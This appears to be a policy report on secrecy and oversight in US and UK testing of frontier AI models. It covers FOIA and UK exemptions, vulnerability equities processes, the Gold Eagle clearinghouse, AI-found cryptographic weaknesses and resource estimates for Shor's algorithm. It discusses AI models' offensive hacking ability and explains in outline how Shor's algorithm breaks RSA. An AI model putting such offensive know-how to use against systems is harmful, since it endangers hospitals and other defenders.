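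Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text in August under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) and sued four agencies on 1 September (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). Its lawyers pointed out that Executive Order 14409 classifies only the benchmarking process, the test that decides whether a model is dangerous enough to count. The order does not classify the rules on early access and trusted partners (Protect Democracy, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion*, 2026).

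On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release anything. It had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026):

- the seven-page framework, dated 31 July;
- a seven-page draft executive order from May, which discusses the government's legal authority;
- 28 messages to AI developers, sent between 25 June and 17 September, about which trusted partners could use a model before its release.

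Bot Mutiny is a little-known site, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal, based on the government's letter. Officials were approving early customers in June, five weeks before they finished the rules for doing so.

The refusal also seems hard to reconcile with what the White House said in August. An official then defended keeping the framework private by saying that the government does not "broadcast" everything that is unclassified, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. In October the government withheld the framework partly on the ground that it was classified. Officials may have classified it in between, which the rules allow even after someone has requested a document, or the August remark may have been careless. Bot Mutiny found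 no court ruling on the exemptions by early November.

### How a finding becomes secret

Classification is the most formal method. An authorised official decides that releasing a piece of information would damage national security and marks it confidential, secret or top secret. To read it, a person needs a clearance for that level and a "need to know", meaning that their job requires the information. An NSA tester might discover that a model can break into a common type of hospital system, while a cleared CAISI scientist working on the same model's chemistry skills never hears of it. A hospital's head of security probably has no clearance at all. Hickok warns that many cybersecurity staff at the American companies that run critical infrastructure also lack clearance.

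Developers impose their own secrecy through confidentiality terms. A company that lends an unreleased model does not want competitors to learn how the model works or where its safeguards fail. A U.S. federal employee who reveals a company's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime. The same finding can be both classified and a trade secret, so it can remain restricted even after the developer permits publication or the government declassifies it.

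#### The American exemptions

FOIA gives anyone a right to ask for federal records, subject to nine exemptions. Four of them matter here:

| Exemption | What it protects | How the government used it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Properly classified information | Framework, partner messages |
| 3 | Information that another law protects | Framework, partner messages |
| 4 | Trade secrets and confidential business information | Partner messages |
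| 5 | Internal advice and privileged communications | Framework, draft order |

An agency normally has to release any part of a document that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. In a lawsuit, it must usually list what it has withheld and why. Protect Democracy (2026) asked for such a list in its original request. The government replied that it could not separate out any passage from the 60 pages. That claim is hard to believe for the framework, since the executive order already describes the 30-day access period and the trusted partners.

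The government's use of Exemption 3 also looks doubtful. It relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects technical signs of an attack and defensive measures that companies share with officials. A list of approved customers does not clearly fit either category. Exemption 4 fits better, because the government says it drew the partners' names from developers' confidential customer lists.

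A 1959 law allows the NSA to withhold information about its activities even if the information is unclassified. NIST has no equivalent, so if a test moves from NIST to the NSA, a requester might be unable to get an unclassified result that they could have obtained from CAISI.

#### Sections 23 and 24 of the British law

Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 does not apply to GCHQ, so nobody can use it to request records from the agency or its National Cyber Security Centre. Section 23 also exempts information in other departments' files if GCHQ or another listed security body supplied it, directly or indirectly, or if it relates to such a body. This exemption is absolute, so departments can withhold the information without weighing the public interest in releasing it.

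Section 24 covers other information that a department needs to withhold to safeguard national security. Officials applying it must weigh the public interest, and the Information Commissioner and then a tribunal can overrule them. Under both sections, a department can also refuse to say whether it holds the information. The Cabinet Office would very likely refuse in this way if someone asked whether GCHQ staff had used Claude Mythos Preview through AISI.

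As a result, the more closely AISI works with the NCSC, the less the public can demand to see, even if the contents are harmless. The NCSC's comments on the design of Zero Energy, for example, are exempt under section 23 even if they contain only routine advice that the centre already gives on its website. AISI's own notes are not exempt merely because it worked with the NCSC, but any passage that repeats or describes the comments could be. AISI can still publish voluntarily, as it did with Zero Energy's results, but it could stop doing so.

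### Who can still check

Several outsiders keep some power to examine the testing bodies, although each sees only part of the work.

| Who checks | What they can see | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence committees | Classified NSA work, in closed sessions | Members can rarely tell the public |
| US science and commerce committees | CAISI's staff, budget and unclassified work | Little access to NSA results |
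| US inspectors general | Their own agency's records, including classified ones | Each covers one agency, and the president can dismiss them |
| US courts | Disputed records, which a judge can read privately | Somebody has to sue, and judges tend to defer on security |
| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | Secret GCHQ material | Ministers can withhold some of it, and AISI is outside its core remit |
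| House of Commons select committees | AISI's leaders and public work | No routine access to secret material |
| UK Information Commissioner and tribunal | Disputed records | Cannot order release in the public interest under section 23 |

The American programme is hard to oversee because the Treasury, the NSA and CISA built the test together, and each has a different inspector general and different committees in Congress. The NSA's inspector general could find out how the agency's director applied the threshold to a model, but would have no authority to investigate why the Treasury agreed to that threshold. Trump also dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including the Defense Department's, which gives their successors a reason to be cautious.

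A seat on the relevant committee doesn't guarantee that a senator will be told what the administration's policy is. On 3 August, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration to ask what its policy was on limiting access to advanced models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026). One of them was Mark Warner, the most senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, and his signature suggests that he hadn't already received a full private briefing.

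Hickok criticises the executive order for giving no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, and for not requiring unclassified summaries for Congress. Leaving out the office matters less than it seems, because it can investigate without an invitation from the president, although intelligence agencies have often resisted it. The lack of summaries is more serious because, without a regular report, members of Congress have to know what to ask about.

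A FOIA lawsuit provides only a narrow check, because the judge decides whether the government may withhold a record, not whether the test is any good. In a 2025 case about the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the court said its main question was whether disclosure would improperly reveal intelligence activities, sources or methods (Department of Justice's *Project for Priv. & Surveillance Accountability, Inc. v. ODNI* (2025)). Test questions based on the NSA's hacking techniques would plainly raise that concern, while the criteria for choosing a hospital or a bank as a trusted partner would raise it much less. However, the government can also classify information for other reasons, such as protecting infrastructure.

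In Britain, two parliamentary committees could each fail to examine a joint project between AISI and GCHQ. MPs who question AISI's directors in public cannot expect them to discuss secret work, while the Intelligence and Security Committee concentrates on the intelligence agencies. That committee has complained for years that ministers place national security work in departments it has no clear right to examine. AISI's move to the Cabinet Office could help a little, because the committee already oversees some of the Cabinet Office's intelligence staff, but ministers would have to agree to add the institute to its remit.

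### The case for secrecy

A public assessment can help criminals choose a model. The Kimi K3 report showed that a model readers could soon download was able to attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access to them, and that its safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive hacking. A novice who didn't know which of a dozen models to try could have saved a lot of effort by reading it.

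A skilled attacker gains less from published test results on a downloadable model, because trying out the model takes little effort. Publishing is more dangerous with a closed model, which the public can use only with safeguards. If testers publish how well it performs without those safeguards, a foreign intelligence service learns how much the model would be worth stealing.

Secrecy also stops developers from training their models specifically to pass a test, which is why Scale AI keeps the questions in its DualChem chemistry benchmark private. Because participation is voluntary, a developer that expected an embarrassing report on launch day might stop sharing its models with the government, and officials would then know no more than the public.

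These arguments are good reasons to hide questions, attack logs and ways around safeguards. They are much weaker reasons to hide that a test took place, which version the testers used or what rules they applied. An attacker would gain little from reading the framework. It sets terms for companies, and officials have already shown it to the largest of them (AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*).

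### The case for publication

Outsiders find mistakes that a tester's colleagues miss, but they need the details to do so. CAISI and AISI based their overall hacking score for Kimi K3 on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, while they scored the other models on more tasks across more subjects. NIST disclosed this in the published assessment and gave the Kimi K3 score a wider margin of error. Readers of the assessment can therefore treat that score with caution, but an official who received only the number in a classified briefing might not know to do so.

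Buyers also need safety warnings. In his June letter, Republican senator Budd (2026) cited CAISI's findings about DeepSeek's security flaws as the kind of research that helps businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He added that open findings help later researchers and organisations that build AI tests. He asked only that the White House let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", which would leave room for classified work with the NSA.

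Publication gives a testing body some influence beyond its legal powers. CAISI cannot order a developer to fix anything, but a bad public report can drive customers away. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argued in July that American vetting has little influence on real outcomes, and counted the halt among the ways the administration had sidelined the centre. Secrecy also harms state governments. Protect Democracy told the court that California's legislators were having to vote on AI standards without seeing the federal rules.

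Publication would also make it harder for the NSA to quietly lower the threshold to get early access to more models, or for the White House to quietly raise it to spare a friendly company.

Hickok compares AI testing unfavourably with drug approval and vehicle safety, where regulators publish their criteria and courts or journalists can later examine the records. The comparison works well for criteria but less well for results, because publishing an AI model's hacking score might help someone to hack, while a car's poor crash rating does not help anyone to cause a crash.

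### Ways to publish less than everything

The simplest compromise is to publish an unclassified summary for each covered model on the day of its public launch. It could list the version, the dates, the subjects and whether the safeguards were on, then give the result as a broad band and state how certain the testers were. A hospital could use that to decide how urgently to patch its systems. AISI already publishes more than this about some models, and there is no sign that developers have abandoned it as a result. However, the agency would choose what goes in the summary, and readers could not tell what it left out.

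Delaying publication gives developers time to fix their safeguards, but AI advances too quickly for the long delays common with secret records. Downloadable models are only four to six months behind the best closed ones at hacking, so a report published six months after a launch would appear at about the time criminals could download an equally capable model, too late to serve as a warning. It would still help historians, auditors and anyone checking whether the testers had been right. A short summary at launch and a fuller report some months later would serve both these readers and those who need a warning, provided the fuller report came out automatically unless an official gave written reasons for withholding it.

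Testers can also decide separately whether to publish their methods and their results. NIST's draft on uplift publishes a method that outsiders can criticise before anyone relies on it, but a buyer learns nothing from it about a particular model. DualChem publishes its scores but keeps its questions private. NIST's new testing platform also grades models on data that nobody else has, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). For hacking tests, publishing scores and withholding questions seems safer and more useful, although readers then have to trust the people who wrote the questions.

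The agencies could keep a threshold secret and still make it hard to change unnoticed. When they adopt one, they could publish a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the document. The hash does not reveal the text, as long as the document includes a long random number to prevent guessing. Any later edit produces a different hash, so an inspector general could check that the agencies were still using the version they had registered. A mismatch would prove that somebody had changed the document, but it would not show whether the change was justified.

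Someone with a security clearance has to make that judgement. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed using outside assessors from federally funded research centres. It modelled the plan on FedRAMP, the programme through which the US government approves cloud services, where independent assessors check the services and officials make the final decision. The federation admits that its plan would take extra time and money, and there is little time if a review lasts at most 30 days. Assessors could check the test in advance and then examine a sample of past decisions, so no launch would have to wait for them.

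The federation has proposed public criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does, such as running a hospital or a water system. The government could publish these criteria now without revealing any customer list or any of the classified test.

Cleared reviewers help the public only if they are allowed to say something publicly afterwards. Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation is a useful model. The reviewer, usually a senior barrister in private practice, reads secret material and writes reports that the government must lay before Parliament. The reports leave out the secrets but can still say that a power is excessive or that officials have misused it. A reviewer for AI with the same access could report whether the NSA had applied its threshold consistently without disclosing the threshold itself.

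## Who decides whether a discovered weakness is repaired or kept

When a government agency finds a flaw in widely used software, it can tell the maker, who can repair it for everybody, or keep quiet and use the flaw to break into a target's computers. It can't do both for long, because a foreign ministry and a British hospital often run the same version of Windows, and a repair protects them equally. The NSA and GCHQ face this choice regularly, since both agencies defend networks and break into them. The United States and Britain each have an equities process, a procedure for deciding which flaws to disclose and which to keep.

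Rob Joyce, who ran White House cyber policy in 2017 after leading the NSA's hacking unit, defended keeping some flaws secret in a statement that Sauter (2017) reprinted in *Document*. He called disclosing everything "tantamount to unilateral disarmament" and argued that hacking helps the government identify attackers and gather evidence against them. He also argued that hostile states will keep looking for flaws whatever the United States does, and that American agencies can't see which ones those states hold, so disclosing the flaws the agencies find probably wouldn't lead to repairs of the same ones.

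His argument works only while a flaw stays secret. The NSA calls a weakness NOBUS ("nobody but us") if it believes only the United States can exploit it, perhaps because the attack needs enormous computing power or rare skill. A hospital is in little danger from such a flaw until someone else finds it or steals the NSA's tool.

### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing. The agency used it for years without telling Microsoft about the flaw. Then a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained NSA tools and advertised them in an online auction. The listing revealed the tools' names, so the NSA knew what it had lost and warned Microsoft, according to Weaver (2019), in *The GCHQ's Vulnerabilities Equities Process*. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue in April.

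In May, hackers whom the American and British governments later linked to North Korea used it to launch WannaCry, ransomware that spread between unpatched computers without any action by users. WannaCry disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England, which had to cancel thousands of appointments. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, blamed governments for stockpiling flaws and called on them to report those they found, according to Tech Monitor.

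In the NSA's defense, the patch was two months old by then, and many victims had not installed it or were running versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer supported. But the hospitals would have had years to install it if the NSA had disclosed the flaw when it first found it. Outsiders can't judge whether the intelligence was worth the damage, because the intelligence is still secret.

The NCSC earned more credit in 2019, when it told Microsoft about BlueKeep, a flaw that let an attacker take complete control of some older Windows machines. Microsoft thought it serious enough to patch even Windows XP. Weaver noted that GCHQ might have reported BlueKeep as soon as it found it, after using it until an adversary caught on, or after catching an adversary using it. He argued that GCHQ would have behaved responsibly in all three cases, but only the first would show that it gives up powerful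 tools voluntarily.

### The American process

The US government wrote its first equities charter in 2010 and kept it secret. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told Zetter that for the first three years only the NSA reviewed the vulnerabilities it found, and that it did so internally (*U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*). The Trump administration published a revised charter in November 2017, amid concern about the government's leaked hacking tools (The Washington Times, 2017).

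A flaw qualifies for review if it is newly discovered and not yet public. The agency that found it sends a description and a recommendation to a secretariat run by the NSA. The secretariat has one business day to alert the other agencies on the Equities Review Board, and they have five to say whether disclosure would affect their work. If they disagree, experts argue the case and the board votes. Its members include the CIA, the NSA and Cyber Command, which conduct hacking operations, and the departments of Homeland Security, Treasury, Energy, State and Commerce (CAISI's parent department).

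The board weighs defence, intelligence and law enforcement, commercial interests, and relations with other countries. Its default is to disclose a flaw unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it. It can also compromise, for example by warning only selected organisations or limiting how agencies use the flaw. The finder should normally tell the maker within seven business days of a vote to disclose. If the board votes to keep a flaw secret, it reviews the flaw every year, or within a day of learning that criminals or foreign states are exploiting it.

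The biggest gap is that an agency need not submit a flaw for review if it bought the flaw under a non-disclosure agreement or received it from a foreign government under a similar arrangement. It must still tell the board's chair. A seller who wants to offer the same flaw to other customers will insist on such an agreement, so the exemption covers flaws that several buyers may already have. These are among the most dangerous to leave unrepaired.

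The public learns very little about the results. A law requires an annual report to the congressional intelligence committees with an unclassified appendix, but only one appendix had appeared when Zetter wrote about it in early 2025. That appendix, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, shows that agencies disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023, of which 29 were new to the process and ten had come before the board in earlier years. The intelligence agencies do not track how many the makers patched.

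Officials used to say that they disclosed more than 90% of the flaws they reviewed. If that was still true of new submissions in 2023, the board kept about three and disclosed 29. It also disclosed ten older flaws, which suggests that a stock had built up over several years. The percentage excludes purchased flaws and gives a minor bug the same weight as one as serious as EternalBlue.

Any administration could also rewrite the charter "with the stroke of a pen", as Andi Wilson, a policy analyst, warned in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017). Congress has since written the reporting duty into law, but not the default of disclosure.

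### The British process

GCHQ published its process for these decisions in November 2018. An Equities Technical Panel of specialists from the intelligence agencies, including the NCSC, first assesses each flaw. Harder cases go to an Equity Board, which can include other departments and is usually chaired by an NCSC official. The NCSC's chief executive leads a committee that checks the process and advises on disputes.

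These officials ask whether the flaw can be repaired, how much intelligence it could provide and how heavily GCHQ relies on it. They also consider who would be exposed without a patch, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users could protect themselves by changing a setting. GCHQ discloses flaws by default and needs "a clear and overriding national security benefit" to keep one secret. ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community* reports that the agency reviews each decision to keep a flaw secret within twelve months of making it. The exceptions include flaws that a partner has already assessed and flaws in products their makers no longer support.

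| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Board of about ten departments and agencies; the NSA runs the secretariat | Panels led mostly by the NCSC and intelligence agencies |
| Default | Disclose | Disclose |
| Review of kept flaws | Every year, or at once if others exploit them | Within twelve months |
| Main exceptions | Flaws under non-disclosure or foreign-partner agreements | Flaws a partner has assessed; unsupported products |
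| Outside check | Intelligence committees in Congress | Investigatory Powers Commissioner |

The NCSC, which is responsible for cyber defence, leads the British process, but it is part of GCHQ. The American secretariat is run by the NSA, the agency with perhaps the most to lose from disclosure. In *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a group of technology companies, welcomed the openness but objected that nearly everyone involved came from the intelligence world. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*, Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, had argued when GCHQ published the process that separating the centre from GCHQ would backfire, because GCHQ would keep looking for flaws and the NCSC would be much less likely to hear about them or have a say.

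Levy is probably right about access, although the American board shows that civilian departments can have a vote without joining an intelligence agency. Britain has a better outside check. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge whose office (IPCO) oversees official surveillance, can inspect the process from within. According to the *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019*, inspectors watched a board meeting and saw careful decisions about individual flaws, but questioned how far GCHQ was assessing the combined risk of all the flaws it kept. IPCO also wanted closer supervision by ministers. The government gave IPCO's oversight of the process a legal basis in December 2022, according to IPCO's *The Equities Process*. Britain publishes no equivalent of the American count.

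### What AI changes

Committees like these can manage a few dozen difficult cases a year. The British government's AI hackathons alone found more than 400 flaws. If a committee spent an hour on each, it would need ten full working weeks, and its members have other jobs. The NSA could find flaws in far more software than the hackathons did.

Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, told Zetter that even software makers struggle to estimate the danger of a single flaw, because they don't know which medical devices or banking machines contain their code. With thousands of flaws, officials would have to decide by category. For example, they could automatically disclose every flaw in hospital software and debate only the exceptions. IPCO's worry about combined risk also becomes more pressing, since the whole stockpile could be too risky even if each decision to keep a flaw was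 reasonable.

AI also weakens the "nobody but us" argument. A 2017 RAND study found that the secret flaws in one collection typically lasted about seven years before somebody disclosed or accidentally removed them, and that outsiders rediscovered only about 5.7% in a year. Scarce human experts had found those flaws. When several companies have models that can search the same code, and comparable downloadable models follow within months, an agency should expect others to find its secrets sooner. It should also find replacements more easily, so it loses less by disclosing each flaw. Both changes favour disclosure. The main argument against it is that attackers can use AI to work out what a patch repaired, which puts organisations that patch slowly, such as hospitals, at risk as soon as the patch appears.

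Government testers can find real flaws during evaluations, as the private tester Irregular did. CAISI is part of the US government, so the American charter would seem to cover any new flaw its staff discover. IPCO's description of the British process covers flaws that analysts find "at GCHQ or elsewhere within government", which could include AISI. Neither institute has published a rule for such cases. If they promised to report every flaw straight to the maker, that would settle the question and reassure developers who lend them models.

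### Gold Eagle, the AI vulnerability clearinghouse

Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 created a separate channel for the large volume of reports, giving the Treasury 30 days to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with voluntary help from AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse was to stop different organisations scanning for the same flaws, find and confirm flaws itself, and coordinate patches. The section's wording doesn't make clear whether the NSA and CISA are joint founders or advisers to the Treasury. In practice, the Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department manage it together, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*.

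The White House launched its AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, on 14 July, twelve days late. A senior official told Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, that government and industry engineers would decide together what to fix first, but the White House wouldn't name the companies. SC Media reported in *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) that the White House also hadn't specified who would run Gold Eagle from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data.

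More detail came in August. If an AI agent finds a flaw in a database that many hospitals use, the agent's owner can submit a report to Gold Eagle, whose software checks that the flaw is real and removes duplicates. A report that meets CISA's standards becomes a case in VINCE, CISA's existing system for connecting people who find flaws with software makers. The database's maker then writes the patch. CISA told ExecutiveGov that VINCE alone couldn't handle the growing number of AI reports (*CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*).

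Removing duplicates is useful because volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, and dozens of AI agents may report the same bug to them. However, Gold Eagle can't make anyone install a patch. Experts interviewed in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) considered the government's promises overblown but thought the project could help organisations decide what to patch first.

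It isn't clear whether flaws handled by Gold Eagle also go through the equities process. Neither the White House order nor the public descriptions of the clearinghouse connect the two. A company's report sent through VINCE is already on its way to the maker, so officials would have to interrupt the normal procedure to keep the flaw secret. A flaw that the clearinghouse discovers itself is a harder case, because it would be new, secret and held by the government, and the equities charter covers such flaws.

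The NSA could also benefit from reported flaws without keeping them secret. If its staff can read incoming reports, they learn about flaws before the makers have repaired them, and hospitals may then take months to install a patch. During that time, the agency could use a flaw against foreign targets while the government truthfully said it had disclosed the flaw. There is no public evidence that the NSA does this, but a company deciding whether to submit a report would reasonably want a written ban on using submissions for hacking and a log of who reads them.

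### The cryptographic findings of December 2026

In December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These discoveries were harder to handle than a software bug. The US government learned of them first, then British officials, then the public.

In a joint statement that OpenAI published on 5 December, both companies said they had promptly reported their findings to the US government and consulted it closely about "what to disclose and when". *NSA'nın yapay zeka şirketlerinden şifrelemede geçici durdurma istediği belirtildi*, a Turkish summary of an Axios report, lists the NSA and CAISI among the recipients. According to the summary, Google had also told both agencies that its models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind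 encryption.

The NSA then reportedly asked the companies to pause such research. heise online's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, which drew on the Financial Times, described a narrower request, under which only small, defined teams would continue, in coordination with the agency. Nobody has confirmed which companies agreed. The joint statement suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic were still running their tests, according to AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).

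On 2 December the NSA warned publicly that unpublished discoveries by leading AI companies seriously threatened systems that protect sensitive information, though not immediately or on a wide scale. The NCSC, which American officials had briefed, supported the warning. Ollie Whitehouse, its chief technology officer, called the discovery new and valid and also saw no immediate danger. According to 444's *Az OpenAI és az Anthropic szerint az ő felfedezéseik miatt adott ki* (2026), the centre advised organisations that hold valuable data and run critical systems to move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. Eight large AI companies then published an open letter calling for the same change.

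The joint statement came three days after the NSA's warning and confirmed where the discoveries had come from and that they did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies withheld the names of the affected algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also restricted access to the findings and said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

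An equities board would struggle with a case like this. No single company can patch a weakness in mathematics, and replacing an algorithm across millions of devices takes years. The government has disclosed that a weakness exists but withheld the details needed to exploit it. The NSA's call for everyone to switch algorithms is good evidence that it takes defence seriously, since the switch would eventually make the weakness useless for spying. But the agency could still exploit the weakness in the meantime, including to read messages it has already recorded. It hasn't said whether it will, or whether the board considered the question.

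### Should governments hear first?

The best reason for telling the government before the public was that there was no quick repair. Publishing the details would have given criminals and foreign spies a head start on every organisation that was slow to switch, such as hospitals, which keep equipment for a decade or more. Officials could also quietly start protecting classified systems, check the companies' work and warn the public with more authority than two firms that sell AI.

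Anthropic had already published findings that posed less danger. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), argued that there was hardly a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was still choosing new ones. Open attacks expose weak candidates before anybody depends on them and give people more reason to trust those that survive.

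Secrecy gives up some of that benefit. Outside cryptographers can't check the December findings or look for related weaknesses, and a hospital can't tell whether to replace its encrypted connections or its software-update system first. The details may not stay secret, either, because the weaknesses have always been in the mathematics, as the joint statement acknowledged, and two companies found such weaknesses separately within months. The companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is a good argument against the NSA's pause, but it also applies to keeping the details secret for long.

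A more basic objection is that "the government" includes the NSA, whose work includes breaking codes. Users in Kenya or Brazil rely on the same cryptography, but no comparable advance notice to their governments has been made public. Western security experts have criticised a 2021 Chinese rule that requires companies to report software flaws to a ministry within 48 hours, because Chinese intelligence services may learn of the flaws before users can protect themselves. The American companies reported voluntarily, which is an important difference, but the NSA gained a similar head start.

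For an ordinary software flaw, these objections should usually prevail. The maker can repair it, so the finder should tell the maker first. Telling an intelligence agency as well mostly adds another potential attacker. For a weakness in mathematics, telling a government early makes sense, provided civilian standards experts hear at the same time as the NSA and the parties agree on a date to publish the details. The decision about whether to use the weakness in the meantime should also go to the equities board, with an outside inspector present, as IPCO has been at GCHQ.

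## Civilian and military uses of quantum technology

A large enough quantum computer could break most of today's public-key cryptography, the encryption and signature methods, such as RSA, whose security rests on mathematical problems believed to be hard. The mathematician Peter Shor published the attack in 1994, whereas the weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic reported in December are not public. No one has yet built a quantum computer large enough to carry out Shor's attack. Such a computer could also help chemists design drugs. Some quantum sensors and networks already work outside the laboratory, and both soldiers and civilians want many of them.

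### Simulating molecules

Chemists struggle to calculate how molecules behave because each electron affects all the others. An ordinary computer needs twice as many values to describe a molecule exactly for every extra place that an electron can occupy, so fifty places require about a quadrillion values. A quantum computer can represent each place with one qubit and make the qubits interact as the electrons would.

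Darío Gil, the Energy Department's under secretary for science, hopes that fault-tolerant quantum computers, which nobody has built yet, will predict the properties of possible drugs, improve catalysts for factories and simulate materials for fusion reactors, according to MeriTalk's *DOE Opens $215M Quantum Genesis Competition for Fault-Tolerant Systems*. The Defense Department expects such computers to advance the same sciences and lead to weapons that are "more lethal, cost-effective, and manufacturable", according to *Department of War Announces $350 Million in Quantum Computing Initiatives* (2026).

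In October the Energy Department published eight problems for judging whether a quantum computer is useful to science, including chemical reactions, the structure of atomic nuclei and equations that describe moving fluids. One suggested demonstration is to simulate a turbulent flow, and companies must compare their results with the best non-quantum methods (The Vanguard USA's *DOE names 8 problems to judge fault-tolerant quantum systems*). Better flow calculations could improve both weather forecasting and missile design.

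### Shor's algorithm with a small number

An RSA public key contains a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. In RSA-2048, the number has 2,048 binary digits, or about 617 decimal digits, and no known method lets ordinary computers factor it in a reasonable time.

Shor's algorithm turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 21, for example, one can start with a number that shares no factor with it, such as 2. Dividing the powers of 2 (2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and so on) by 21 leaves remainders of 2, 4, 8, 16, 11 and 1. These six remainders then repeat in the same order, so the pattern has a period of 6.

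Because the sixth remainder is 1, 21 must divide 2⁶ − 1, which is 63. The period is even, so this number splits neatly in two:

2⁶ − 1 = (2³ − 1) × (2³ + 1) = 7 × 9

21 divides 7 × 9 = 63 but doesn't divide 7 or 9, so it must share a factor with each. It shares the factor 7 with 7 and the factor 3 with 9, and 3 × 7 = 21. An ordinary computer can find shared factors quickly, even for enormous numbers.

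Some starting numbers fail. The powers of 4, for example, leave remainders of 4, 16 and 1, which repeat with a period of three. An odd period can't be halved, so the user has to choose another number. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026), which checks the mathematics with proof software, puts the chance that one attempt on RSA-2048 fails at no more than one half. The chance that three attempts all fail would then be at most one in eight.

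The quantum computer is needed only to find the period, which for RSA-2048 is far too long to find by listing remainders. It puts its qubits into a combination of a vast number of exponents and calculates the remainders for all of them together. Measuring the qubits at this stage would reveal only one random exponent and its remainder, so the computer first applies the quantum Fourier transform, which makes the possibilities interfere. A measurement then probably gives a number from which an ordinary computer can deduce the period. Anyone can check the answer by multiplying the two primes.

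### How large the machine would have to be

Physical qubits make errors far too often to complete a calculation this long. Engineers therefore spread each "logical" qubit, the kind the algorithm uses, across many physical ones so that the machine can detect and correct errors as it runs. *Resource Estimation via Efficient Compilation of Key Quantum Primitives* (2026) gives a deliberately simple example for RSA-2048 that uses 4,096 logical qubits made of 729 physical qubits each, or about 3 million physical qubits in total, though more careful designs need far fewer.

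In May 2025 Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, estimated that fewer than a million noisy qubits could factor an RSA-2048 number in less than a week. Two groups have since published much lower qubit counts for other types of hardware.

| Date of estimate | Type of qubit | Physical qubits | Time for RSA-2048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Superconducting circuits | Under 1 million | Under a week |
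| March 2026 | Neutral atoms | 11,000 to 14,000 | Years |
| March 2026 | Neutral atoms | About 102,000 | 97 days |
| October 2026 | Cat qubits | 22,593 | 3.14 days |
| October 2026 | Cat qubits | About 611,000 | 1.25 hours |

The March figures come from *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026). In its design, laser beams hold individual atoms and move them so that distant qubits can interact. This allows denser error-correcting codes, but the atoms are slow.

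The October figures come from *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026). A cat qubit is a superconducting circuit that suppresses bit flips, one of the two main kinds of error, in which a 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse. The machine can then use most of its spare qubits to correct the other kind. The design uses 1,433 logical qubits and needs between nine and ten runs on average, each lasting just under eight hours.

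The October estimate depends on hardware that doesn't exist, with qubits that go about 100 years without a bit flip. Pappalardo and colleagues acknowledge that even two months, which a much smaller calculation would need, is far beyond anything measured so far. They estimate that the machine would need roughly 45,000 qubits if bit flips came about once an hour. Doubling the rate of the other type of error matters much less, raising the total to 25,673 qubits and the time to 3.63 days. Most of the team works for Alice & Bob, a French company that makes cat qubits. The March estimate also comes from a company, Oratomic in California.

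Experiments with neutral atoms have progressed but are not close to this scale. Researchers have run error-corrected operations on up to 500 atoms, and others have trapped about 6,100 in one array but not yet computed with them. A recent experiment took several milliseconds for each round of error checking, whereas Cain and colleagues assume one millisecond. The US Government Accountability Office confirmed in October that today's quantum computers can't break the encryption federal agencies use (The Vanguard USA's *DARPA adds four teams to final stage of quantum benchmarking*).

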